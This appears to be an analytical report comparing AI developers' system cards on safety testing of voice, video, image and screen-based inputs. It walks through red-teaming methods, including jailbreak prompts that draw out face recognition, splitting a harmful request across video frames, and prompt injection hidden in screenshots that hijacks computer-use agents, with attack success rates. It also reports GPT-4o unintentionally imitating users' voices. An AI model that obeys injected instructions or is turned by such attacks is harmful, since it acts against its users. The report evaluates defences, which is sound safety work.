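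A transcript can also lose the timing of a conversation. GPT-Live's main new ability is to listen and respond continuously, and OpenAI had seen GPT-4o's safety weaken under conditions that included interruptions. The tables have no separate result for interruptions, although red-teamers tried what OpenAI calls "audio-specific perturbations".

In live use, system-level safeguards check the conversation as it happens and can interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. The card does not make clear whether these safeguards were active in the scored tests. A text filter can hold back a typed reply until it has checked all of it, but in a live conversation the user may hear the start of a harmful sentence before the safeguards stop it. GPT-4o's equivalent filter worked from transcripts, so it would have missed anything that only the tone revealed.

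OpenAI has since published a card for GPT-Live-1.1. Its results are unconfirmed.

### Google DeepMind's voice models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) is the card for a model of the same name that accepts audio, images, video and text, and can reply in speech. The card gives detailed results on the model's abilities. On Big Bench Audio, a test with 1,000 recordings, the model scored 95.9% at its high thinking setting and 70.5% at its minimal one. Its best score was 36.1% on Audio MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model can follow instructions and stay consistent through a long spoken conversation.

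The card lists the kinds of safety evaluations Google DeepMind carried out and six types of harmful content its policies aim to prevent, but it contains no safety results. For risks and mitigations, it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the model Flash Live is based on.

The Gemini 3 Pro card is a poor substitute for separate Flash Live results. Gemini 3 Pro accepts audio but replies only in text, so tests of it cannot cover spoken replies, and the card's safety table has no row for audio. Google DeepMind also lists possible deterioration over conversations with many exchanges as one of Gemini 3 Pro's main risks. People use live voice models for such conversations, so separate results for Flash Live would be especially useful.

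Google DeepMind could convert its safety prompts into speech, as OpenAI did in 2024, and may have done so without publishing the results. It converted typed prompts into speech for ComplexFuncBench, a test in which the model has to make travel bookings through a series of software calls. The gap in Big Bench Audio scores between thinking settings suggests that the company should test safety at more than one setting, since a model that understands less of a recording may also miss signs of danger.

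The March card may not be the latest version. Google DeepMind now lists a combined card for Flash Live and a text-to-speech model, updated on 15 April. It is unconfirmed whether the update added safety results.

The August card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), also describes safety evaluations without giving results, but it is more specific about ordinary errors. The translation model can have trouble identifying the language when a speaker has a non-native accent, and background noise can cause faults in the translated speech. Tests with clean synthetic prompts would miss these errors. Some of them could affect safety, for example if the model mistranslated a caller's description of an overdose.

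Translation also makes it harder to define a safe response. If a speaker makes a threat, a faithful translation repeats it, but a softened version could leave the listener in danger. The card refers to Gemini 3 Pro, a general model, for its safety policies and has no separate rule for translating harmful speech.

Google DeepMind's newest voice card, dated 24 September 2026, covers Gemini 3.8 Audio. In the launch post *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking*, Ouyang and Jaganathan (2026) call two of the models it covers Google's most advanced live dialogue models yet. It is unconfirmed whether the card includes safety results, so the pattern from March and August may no longer hold.

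### Anthropic's voice feature

According to TrustList, Claude Fable 5.2 accepts text and images. Anthropic also offers a voice feature, but it is unconfirmed how the feature passes speech to the model and whether any Anthropic system card covers it.

If a separate speech recogniser transcribes the user's words first, Anthropic's text tests would cover most of the risk, apart from transcription errors and anything conveyed only by the user's voice. If the model receives the audio directly, text tests would be much weaker evidence, and Anthropic would need speech tests like OpenAI's.

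### Video in the Gemini and GPT-4o cards

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) lists video and audio as inputs for models going back to Gemini 1.5. It is unconfirmed whether that report or the earlier one on Gemini 1.5 includes a safety test with video. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) lists "agentic video understanding" among the model's features.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) illustrates why a separate row for video would help. Compared with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the score for unsafe text responses fell by 0.4 percentage points and the score for images did not change, but the multilingual score rose by 5.4 points. The table marks all three rows "lower is better", so the rise is a regression. (This also supports reading the plus sign for images in the Gemini 3 Pro card as a regression.) The table would not have shown the multilingual regression without a separate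 row for it. Gemini 3.8 Flash also accepts audio and video, but the table has no row for either, so a similar regression there would not appear.

The results in the image row don't show how safely a model handles video. A clip might show a dangerous question one word at a time on a series of cards, so that no single frame contains the whole request. The request may also depend on the soundtrack, as when a narrator says "now do the same with this" while the camera shows a weapon part. A model may also have to notice a few harmful seconds in an hour of ordinary footage. Refusals may carry over from still images to video, as OpenAI found they did from text to speech, but developers would have to test this.

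Google DeepMind may test video without listing it separately. Its specialist red-teamers checked Gemini 3.8 Flash against the content policies and found safety similar to or better than its predecessor's, but the card does not specify which kinds of input they used. It is unconfirmed whether the Gemini Omni Flash card includes safety results for video inputs.

In the last phase of OpenAI's external red-teaming of GPT-4o, 65 people held live conversations with the model through the iPhone app, using audio and video prompts. The system card gives no separate safety score for video, so readers can't tell how the model performed on it.

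### Video tests for robots

Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a model that interprets video from a robot's cameras, plans a task and passes instructions to another model that controls the robot's movements. Google DeepMind's card for the model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), reports "significant gains" in following safety instructions and monitoring human safety. The card gives no scores and refers readers to a release post and a safety technical report.

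The release post *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes two benchmarks. Safety Instruction Following tests whether the model respects physical limits when it reasons about a task. For example, if the rules require a robot to use both arms for objects over 10 kilograms and to leave anything over 20 kilograms, the model must pick out the objects it may lift. Human Proximity tests whether the model can detect people. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 outperformed its predecessor ER 1.6 and other leading models on both benchmarks, but they do not say how much of either uses video rather than still images.

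They also found that ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only after the area was clear. This is closer to a real safety test on video, because the model has to respond as the scene changes. The post does not give the number of trials or failures. One successful stop is little evidence that a robot can work safely beside people, and it would be more useful to know how often it fails to stop.

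Other results in the post measure how well the model follows events in video. In one test, it had to find the moment when something important happened, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It was 91.3% accurate, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. The test did not measure detection of people, but someone walking at 1.4 metres per second would cover about 1.3 metres in that time, enough to come within reach of a robot arm. In another test, the model sorted video frames into five stages of progress through a task and was right 57.4% of the time.

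*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. It measures whether the model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. ER 2's scores on it are unconfirmed.

All of these tests concern accidents, so they do not show whether the model would refuse a user who uploaded a video of a crime and asked how to copy it. Google DeepMind's only reported result on harmful content is that ER 2 complies with the company's policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, with no separate result for video.

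Google DeepMind forbids using its robotics models for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transport. Its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, a page about earlier robot models, describes those models' ability to stop when people approach as part of ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

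## How do the cards treat photographs and voices of real people?

OpenAI has published refusal rates for requests to name a person from a photograph or a voice, but the latest confirmed figures date from April 2025. Its cards for image generators report how well the safeguards work as a whole but give no separate score for uploaded photographs of real people. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini Omni Flash, a model that can edit uploaded video, has no safety results.

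Besides naming people or guessing their traits, a model can work out where a photograph was taken. A generator can alter a picture or clip to show the person doing something they never did.

### Naming a person in a photograph

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes tests of whether the model would identify people in photographs and how accurately it did so. OpenAI used public collections of celebrity photographs, pictures of members of the US Congress and, for less public individuals, photographs of employees. With its safeguards in place, the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people, and its accuracy fell to 0%. A chart in the card shows the model's ability to recognise people, but the text gives no figure for its performance before the safeguards.

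The model scored 0% because it refused to answer, so the score doesn't show that it couldn't recognise faces. OpenAI's accuracy tests offered five possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 20%. The model probably still had the ability, and a jailbreak might have brought it out.

In the card for its o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI (2025) reported separate scores for ordinary and adversarial prompts. It does not define the scores, but they appear to be the share of responses that correctly refused:

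| Test | Prompts | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person identification | Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Person identification | Adversarial | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Ungrounded inference | Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Ungrounded inference | Adversarial | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

All three models had perfect scores when the user simply asked who was in the picture. With adversarial prompts, which the card doesn't describe, o1 failed 23% of the time and o3 failed 5%. GPT-4V's 98% may therefore have been a poor guide to how that model would handle a determined user.

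GPT-4V also refused to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. Otherwise, a user could have compared a stranger's picture with named photographs from social media until one matched.

These refusals made the model less useful to blind users. By September 2023, 16,000 blind and low-vision people were testing Be My AI, a tool that used GPT-4V to describe photographs. Testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, including their own and those of people they met. OpenAI responded by working on ways to describe faces without naming anyone. It left open whether visually impaired people should get special consideration, and whether a model should name public figures such as Alan Turing.

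### Guessing traits and locations

OpenAI tested how accurately GPT-4V guessed gender, age and race from public sets of face photographs. Accuracy was similar across demographic groups, but OpenAI still trained the model to refuse most such requests, reasoning that some groups could be harmed more than others even if the model was equally accurate for all of them. For example, a model that guesses race equally well for everyone could still help someone sort people by race.

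OpenAI deals separately with ungrounded inferences, which are conclusions that the image and text cannot support, such as which of two people is more dangerous or what job a woman has. OpenAI trained GPT-4V on examples from red-teaming, and the model then refused 100% of requests for such inferences in an internal test. OpenAI reports before-and-after figures only for the style of refusals, with the share that were suitably short rising from 7.5% to 50%.

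Testing a model with direct questions can miss stereotypes that appear in otherwise ordinary replies. When red-teamers asked an early version of GPT-4V to advise a woman in a picture, it focused on body weight and body positivity, although they had not asked it to judge her appearance.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V could identify where photographs were taken, using public sets of photographs, and found that in most cases it could get no closer than the city. The card's text gives no score for this test, and its list of requests about people that the model refuses does not include location. For someone hiding from an abusive partner, revealing their location could be more dangerous than revealing their name, which the partner already knows.

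The city-level limit is also out of date. o3 and o4-mini can crop an image and search the web while they reason, so they could zoom in on a shop sign and look up its address. The OpenAI card's section on risks from image inputs covers person identification and ungrounded inference, but not location.

### Recognising and imitating voices

The GPT-4o card from 2024 is more informative about voices because OpenAI reports scores from before and after its safety training:

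| Test | Early GPT-4o | Released GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker when it should | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Identifies a speaker when it should | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Responds correctly to questions about traits | 0.60 | 0.84 |

OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to identify people by their voices, but allowed it to use what they said. If a stranger recites "four score and seven years ago", the model should name Abraham Lincoln as the source. If a celebrity reads a random sentence, it should refuse to identify the speaker. The second row shows a drawback of this caution, since the released model still failed to give an acceptable identification in 17% of the cases that called for one.

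The trait score is harder to interpret because it combines two rules. GPT-4o should refuse to guess a speaker's intelligence, religion or criminal history, which a voice cannot establish, but it may describe an accent if it hedges. The 16% failure rate could therefore include guesses about religion, which might harm the speaker, or refusals to describe an accent, which would mostly be a nuisance.

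GPT-4o can also generate speech, and in rare cases during testing it unintentionally imitated the user's voice. OpenAI added a classifier that compares the model's speech with a list of approved voices and stops the output if they don't match. In internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation from the approved voices. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, so 4–5% of its alarms were false. OpenAI considered the remaining risk minimal.

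The newer GPT-Live card, from July 2026, has no equivalent scores. Red-teamers tested speaker identification, sensitive traits and impersonation with the system-level safeguards off. OpenAI reports that the models followed its policy on voice cloning and impersonation by default, but does not give the number of attempts or failures.

The red-teamers also tested child-like voices. Here, inferring the speaker's age could protect the user, because the model could respond more carefully to a child. The card does not explain how OpenAI reconciles this with its rules against guessing about speakers.

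### Do newer cards still report these tests?

The image categories in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* and the later GPT-5.6 tables all concern harmful content, and none covers identifying people or guessing their traits. The GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 cards may report such tests elsewhere, but this is unconfirmed.

Perfect scores would be a good reason to retire the ordinary identification test, but not the adversarial ones, where o4-mini still failed 12% of the time on identification and 19% on ungrounded inference.

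Google DeepMind's image result for Gemini 3 Pro covers its content policies, none of which specifically concerns identifying a stranger or guessing a person's traits. It is unconfirmed whether Google DeepMind's newest cards, or any of Anthropic's, include tests of either behavior.

### How ChatGPT checks an uploaded photograph

OpenAI's image generators can edit photographs as well as create pictures from text, so a user could upload a photograph of a colleague and type "show this person being arrested". The photograph is harmless, and the words would be acceptable for a fictional character, but the combination is a request for a damaging fake.

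OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes three checks. First, classifiers examine the request and refuse it if it appears to break OpenAI's policies. If the request passes, a separate "safety reasoning model" examines the uploaded image and the text sent to the generator, then examines the finished picture before the user sees it. In the arrest example, the check on the finished picture might recognise a realistic arrest scene, but it would also have to determine that the person was real and the event invented.

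OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports that the system now analyzes the uploaded image and the prompt together to detect malicious edits. This directly addresses the arrest example, because the system can evaluate the requested edit to that particular photograph. The system also now uses language models for the first check on the request.

### Results for ChatGPT Images

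For Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures and turned them into images in two modes. Thinking mode uses reasoning and tools before it generates a picture. An AI grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus:

| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
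| Of those, caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by either check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The checks missed a larger share of the forbidden images in thinking mode, but that mode produced fewer of them. OpenAI explains that thinking mode often turns a harmful request into a safe picture. The missed images made up about 0.9% of all generated images in standard mode and about 0.8% in thinking mode.

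The prompt check caught 60 standard-mode images that the image check had missed, so the two layers together were better than either alone. But the table does not separate the results of the check on uploaded photographs from those of the check on finished pictures. The card also doesn't give the number of test prompts, if any, that included a photograph.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI tested two models, Sunburst and Flare, against Images 2.0. These are the shares of adversarial prompts that led to an unsafe image the safeguards would not have blocked, overall and in the categories most relevant to real people:

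| Category | Images 2.0 | Sunburst | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |
| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Abuse | 2.54% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Other | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |

Fake or compromising depictions of real people fall under "Other", together with religious satire, jailbreak attempts and what OpenAI calls "image-based requests". Better results for the rest of the category could therefore hide a weakness in handling photographs of real people. Some fakes may also fall under the sexual or political categories, but the card does not separate real people from invented ones there either.

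None of the improvements in the table is statistically significant. The card doesn't give the number of prompts, but the smallest set consistent with the sexual-content percentages has 193. With a set that size, Images 2.0 would have let through four images and Sunburst one. The result is encouraging but can't show that the new combined analysis works. OpenAI could test the analysis by running the same edits with and without it, using photographs of consenting employees.

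The two cards' overall figures are not comparable. Images 2.0 let through about 0.9% in its own card but 1.64% in the later one, so the test or the counting method must have changed.

Neither card reports how often the safeguards block acceptable edits, such as restoring a damaged family photograph. Such errors can be common. In tests of whether a model would call OpenAI's image generation tool, GPT-4o avoided unnecessary refusals in 86% of cases, compared with 55% for o3. OpenAI described the models as performing at parity, but only their safety scores, 0.96 and 0.98, were close.

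OpenAI also adds an invisible watermark and metadata recording an image's origin. These measures may help a victim show that a picture is fake, but they do not stop anyone from making it. The company has since released Images 2.6, which has its own card on OpenAI's safety page. That card's results for real people are unconfirmed.

### Sora 2 and Gemini Omni Flash

OpenAI took a stricter approach with Sora 2, its video generator. When Sora 2 launched in September 2025, the company restricted uploads of realistic images of people and all video uploads, according to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). It also blocked videos of real people unless they had agreed to the use of their likeness through a feature called cameo. If software detected a possible child in an upload, OpenAI applied tighter limits to any video made from it.

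The Sora 2 card is unusual in giving a separate result for real people. OpenAI used a version of the model that follows harmful requests, then measured how much of the unsafe output its filters blocked. The filters blocked 98.40% of adult nudity and sexual content that used someone's likeness, compared with 96.04% when no likeness was involved. They still allowed 97.60% of acceptable content that used a likeness.

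These results cover only the finished videos, so they do not show how well Sora 2 detected people in uploaded images. The card also reports no separate likeness results for violence or political persuasion, although a fake video of a politician could do great damage without any nudity.

OpenAI later relaxed the upload rule. Its post *Creating with Sora safely* (March 2026) explains that users could make videos from photographs of family and friends if they declared that the people shown had consented. OpenAI relied on the user's word for these uploads, whereas people who appeared through the cameo feature, by then renamed "characters", gave permission themselves and could withdraw it. OpenAI applied stricter content limits to uploads to compensate, but the post gives no test results for them. The original card was by then out of date on what Sora allowed. OpenAI closed the product on 26 April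 2026.

Gemini Omni Flash, from May 2026, generates and edits video with sound. Google DeepMind's card lists automated tests, human red-teaming and production filters, but it gives no results and does not explain how the filters treat an upload of a real person. The model can change what somebody says in a video, but Google DeepMind restricted that ability while it studied how to release it safely. This restriction protects people more reliably than a filter with an unknown error rate. However, the card mentions no similar limit on changing what a person appears to do.

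### An audit of 14 generators

*Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, reviews the public documents for 14 popular image and video generators chosen from two public leaderboards. The researchers read each model or system card by hand and recorded whether it reported any evaluation concerning children, explicit sexual content or child sexual abuse material.

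| What the audit found | Generators |
|---|---|
| Card covers all three subjects | Sora, Sora 2 |
| Card covers explicit content only | DALL-E 3 |
| Card covers none of the three | Imagen 4, Veo 3.1, FLUX.1, DeepSeek Janus, SDXL, Z-Image |
| No public card | Runway Gen 4.5, Grok Imagine, Midjourney, Pika, Luma |

Like the Omni Flash card, Google's documentation for Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 lacks detail. Kale and colleagues assessed what developers had published without testing the generators, and they warn that safeguards may exist even where they are not documented.

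The audit gave Sora 2 a positive mark for all three subjects, but the card's table of results has no row for children or child sexual abuse material. The card describes the safeguards and refers readers to the earlier Sora card for details. The audit therefore shows which developers discuss child safety, and even fewer may publish a measured result.

Developers have a legal reason to publish less about testing for child sexual abuse material, since intentionally generating it is illegal in the United States, even to test a model. According to Kale and colleagues, developers either test harmless substitutes or avoid such tests. In their own substitute test, the researchers trained a model on pictures of blond people without glasses and other people with glasses. The model could then generate blond people with glasses, a combination it had never seen. By analogy, a generator trained on ordinary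 pictures of children and on adult sexual content might combine the two, even if its developer had removed all abuse material from the training data.

Uploaded photographs add a more direct route to abuse. Kale and colleagues describe offenders who use editing tools to sexualise ordinary pictures of children and then blackmail the children. They cite a survey in which one in 17 Americans aged 13 to 17 reported being a victim of fake nude images. Developers can legally publish some relevant evidence, such as how reliably their software detects a child in an ordinary uploaded photograph, but the Sora 2 card gives no figure for this.

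### Grok and uploaded photographs

In early 2026, authorities opened inquiries into how Grok, the AI system made by Elon Musk's company xAI, altered uploaded photographs. The inquiries' exact dates and outcomes are unconfirmed.

Kale and colleagues found no public card for Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. Users, journalists and the people in the photographs therefore could not consult a card to learn whether xAI had tested edits of real people, how its filters handled uploads or how often they failed. xAI may have run such tests privately, and it may have published a card since the audit.

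A card would have helped only if it covered photographs. One like Google DeepMind's for Omni Flash would have confirmed that xAI did some red-teaming, but it would not have shown whether testers had tried to get the model to undress a stranger in a holiday photo. Sora 2's separate score for sexual content involving a real person's likeness is much closer to what those readers needed.

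## Do the cards test hidden instructions in what an agent sees on a screen?

Anthropic's cards report how often hidden instructions redirect an agent that operates a graphical interface. This is close to a test of injection through images alone. Anthropic's browser results combine instructions in screenshots with instructions in page text. OpenAI's GPT-6 models resisted 96.23% to 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in internal tests, but whether any of those instructions reached the models as images is unconfirmed. The confirmed figures for Google DeepMind's models come from sources other than its own cards.

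### How words on a screen reach the model

A computer-use agent works in a loop. Software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, which replies with an action, such as clicking at certain coordinates or typing text. The software carries out the action and takes another screenshot, repeating the process until the task is finished.

The agent can't ignore every instruction on the screen, because some are legitimate, such as "enter your reference number here" on a bank's payment form. It has to judge which ones serve the user's request.

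Words on a web page can reach the model as pixels in a screenshot, as text that software extracts from the page (a page read), or as the output of another tool, such as a mail program that returns the body of a message. Only the screenshot tests visual input. It may show words that the extracted text lacks, such as writing inside a picture. A card that mentions injections in "tool results" doesn't specify the route, because a screenshot can be the result of a tool call.

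OpenAI's image input evaluation, first used for an agent, doesn't cover this problem, because the harmful requests in it come from the user.

### Anthropic's computer-use test

Anthropic tests computer use with Shade, an automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan. Shade makes 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios and improves its attacks against those same scenarios. Anthropic considers this deliberately generous to the attacker, since a real attacker would seldom know the exact target or get so many tries.

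The card for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic published in September 2026, gives these attack success rates. "Thinking" means that the model reasons at length before it acts, and "probes" are software that checks incoming material for injected instructions:

| Model | Thinking | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
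|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | On | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Fable 5 | On | 2.50% | 1.93% | 6 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | On | 0.18% | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | Off | 3.57% | 3.29% | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5 | On | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5 | Off | 4.86% | 1.04% | 7 of 14 | 4 of 14 |

The model works directly with the graphical interface in this test, so the instructions very probably arrived in screenshots, although Anthropic does not state this in the card. Two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. Anthropic considers the difference from the five successes against Opus 5 too small to be meaningful.

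The figure for Opus 5 with thinking off corrects an earlier error. Anthropic reported 0.39% in the July Opus 5 card, about a ninth of the corrected rate. Gray Swan later found that the runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. Readers of the July card would have concluded that thinking made little difference to Opus 5's resistance, but turning it off raised the attack success rate about twentyfold.

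The probes also seem to help less on screens than in code. With thinking off, they cut successful attacks on Opus 5 from 3.61% to 0.42% in Shade's coding test, but only from 3.57% to 3.29% in computer use. Fable 5 shows a similar contrast. The probes may detect suspicious text more reliably than suspicious images, which would be a serious weakness in an agent that works from screenshots. But Sonnet 5 with thinking off is an exception, and the coding attacks differ from the computer-use attacks in more than format. Anthropic could settle the question by testing the same instructions both as text and in an image.

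### When a safeguard weakens the agent

In its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported prompt injection results only for Mythos 5. It reasoned that the results also applied to Fable 5, whose extra classifiers would add protection. Attacks succeeded in 0.82% of computer-use attempts against Mythos 5. When Anthropic later published results for Fable 5 itself, the rate was 2.50%.

The classifiers are meant to prevent misuse by users, but they probably made the agent easier for outsiders to hijack. When a request looks like risky cybersecurity work, they pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, against which 7.14% of attack attempts succeeded on the computer-use test. The effect is clearest in the coding test, where Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests sent to Fable 5 that received a valid response. The attack success rate in that test was 9.70% for Fable 5, compared with 0.45%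 for Mythos 5.

Fable 5.1 has the same problem, but computer use triggers it less often. About 10% of its requests in that test went to the older Opus 4.8, and one of the two successful attacks came through that model.

### Why a low rate can still mean a likely success

Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes and waits for agents to read it. Suppose each attempt has a 0.07% chance of success, Fable 5.1's rate in the computer-use test, and the attempts are independent:

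Chance that all 1,000 attempts fail: (1 − 0.0007)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50

Chance that at least one succeeds: 1 − 0.50 = 0.50

An attack that fails more than 99.9% of the time would therefore have a 50% chance of working at least once. In practice, copies of one email might all fail for the same reason, or succeed against many users at once.

In Gray Swan's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, repeated attempts succeeded less often than independent attempts would have. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The difference is probably because some scenarios resist almost every attack while others are easy to break, so extra attempts on a resistant scenario achieve little.

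The same pattern appears in results for Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, which VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's February 2026 card. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one attack succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those last two percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use tests. If Anthropic calculated them that way, all 200 attempts failed in three scenarios even without safeguards.

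Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, so a text-based test alone would not have revealed its weakness to instructions hidden on screens.

### Anthropic's browser test

For agents that use a web browser, Anthropic built its own set of test environments, with attacks from professional red-teamers. A program in each environment checks whether the attack worked. The attacker gets ten attempts per environment, and the agent runs in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product. The July card used 129 environments and the September card 110. These are the shares of successful attempts with thinking on:

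| Model | July, no safeguards | July, auto mode | September, no safeguards | September, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Not listed | Not listed | 2.64% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Not listed | Not listed | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 2.09% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 0.28% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | Not listed | Not listed |

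In both cards, Anthropic describes the attacks as "viewed via screenshots or page reads" and reports a combined rate for the two. A model could resist every instruction in page text but be vulnerable to those in images, or the reverse, and the combined rate would not show it. Since the environments already contain both kinds of attack, Anthropic could publish separate rates without running a new test.

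Auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. It stopped every attack on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The July result prompted The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article also mentions that OpenAI admitted in December that the problem might never be fully solved.

"Solved" is too strong a word for what the test showed. Even if the 110 September environments were a random sample of real attacks, zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.7% of environments, at 95% confidence. They were not a random sample. Anthropic developed the September attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reused them on the newer ones. The card does not describe any attempt to adapt them to auto mode, which a determined attacker would do.

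Neither September column matches what a Cowork user gets with auto mode off. The probes always run in Cowork, so no Cowork user gets the "no safeguards" version, and Anthropic gives no rate for the probes alone.

The June card is more useful here because it includes results for the safeguards in use at the time. Those safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Mythos 5 from 29.7% to 6.5%, but at least one attack still succeeded in 25 of the 129 environments. Anthropic then developed the updated safeguards that brought the rate to zero.

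Older safeguards sometimes did little to stop attacks. In an earlier post on browser defences, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 without safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

Switching to older models also made attacks more likely to succeed in the browser test. Opus 4.8 handled 11% of Fable 5.1's attempts but accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. That implies a success rate of roughly one in six after a switch to Opus 4.8, compared with fewer than one in 100 when Fable 5.1 responded without a switch. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found all were in low-severity scenarios.

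### Gray Swan's benchmark

Anthropic also reports results from Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan created with model developers and government institutes in the UK and US. The attacks come from public red-teaming competitions, and Gray Swan kept those that worked against several models. A successful attack would cause serious harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment.

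The September version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks covering coding, tool use and graphical computer use. For Fable 5.1, the overall chance of a successful attack was 0.1% after one attempt and 1.0% after 15. After 15 attempts, it was 4.1% in graphical computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. This is the best evidence in these cards that Fable 5.1 is most vulnerable in graphical computer use, which the overall figure of 1.0% doesn't show.

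The scenarios differ between the three settings, so images may not account for the whole gap. The card gives no such breakdown for other developers' models.

The success rate of attacks on Opus 5 after 15 attempts more than doubled between versions of the benchmark, from 2.0% in July, with 28 scenarios, to 4.8% in September. Anthropic had also switched on its general misuse classifiers for the September test, as part of stricter security rules for outside testing.

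### Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2

In its Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model is more resistant than Opus 5. But the card's summary warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Those circumstances and the rates for instructions hidden on screens are unconfirmed, as are Fable 5.2's injection results.

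### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI reports the share of attacks a model resists, while Anthropic reports the share that succeed. The GPT-6 models resisted 96.23% to 99.79% of injections, so 0.21% to 3.77% succeeded. Over 100 independent attempts, those rates would give an attacker a 19% to 98% chance of at least one success. It is unconfirmed which figures belong to GPT-6 Astra and which to GPT-6.2, and whether the instructions arrived as pixels, page text or tool output. Results from OpenAI's own Gray Swan evaluation are also unconfirmed.

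A model can score near-perfectly on an old test, like the two that OpenAI retired, and still show a clear weakness on a new one. Anthropic reports that in the July version of Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time after one attempt and 20.0% after 15. The rates after 15 attempts were higher for the smaller Terra (30.4%) and Luna (43.9%). Anthropic had retired an older Gray Swan benchmark for much the same reason that OpenAI retired its two tests.

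Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is built to operate a browser from screenshots, so its card would be a natural place to report how often visual injections succeed, but it is unconfirmed whether that card or any later Gemini document does so. In the September version of Gray Swan's benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from outside Anthropic, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. That figure combines all the settings Gray Swan tested it in, so it does not show how well Gemini resists instructions on a screen.

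## What do the cards say about how red-teaming was done?

OpenAI's accounts of red-teaming with speech and images have become shorter since 2024. For GPT-4o, OpenAI gave the number of outside testers, the languages they spoke and the inputs they used in each of four phases. For GPT-Live in 2026, it listed topics and rounds but not the number of testers or failures. Google DeepMind uses nearly the same paragraph for successive Gemini models and does not separate text from other inputs. Anthropic gives the most numbers, but all the confirmed figures involving images come from tests of hidden instructions on screens.

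### What a reader needs to know

The value of a red-teaming exercise depends on who does it and how. To judge one, a reader needs answers to eight questions:

- Who took part, and how many people were there?
- Which languages did they use?
- How many hours, rounds or attempts did they have?
- Which kinds of input did they try?
- Which version of the model did they attack?
- Were the system-level safeguards on?
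- What did they find?
- What did the developer change afterwards?

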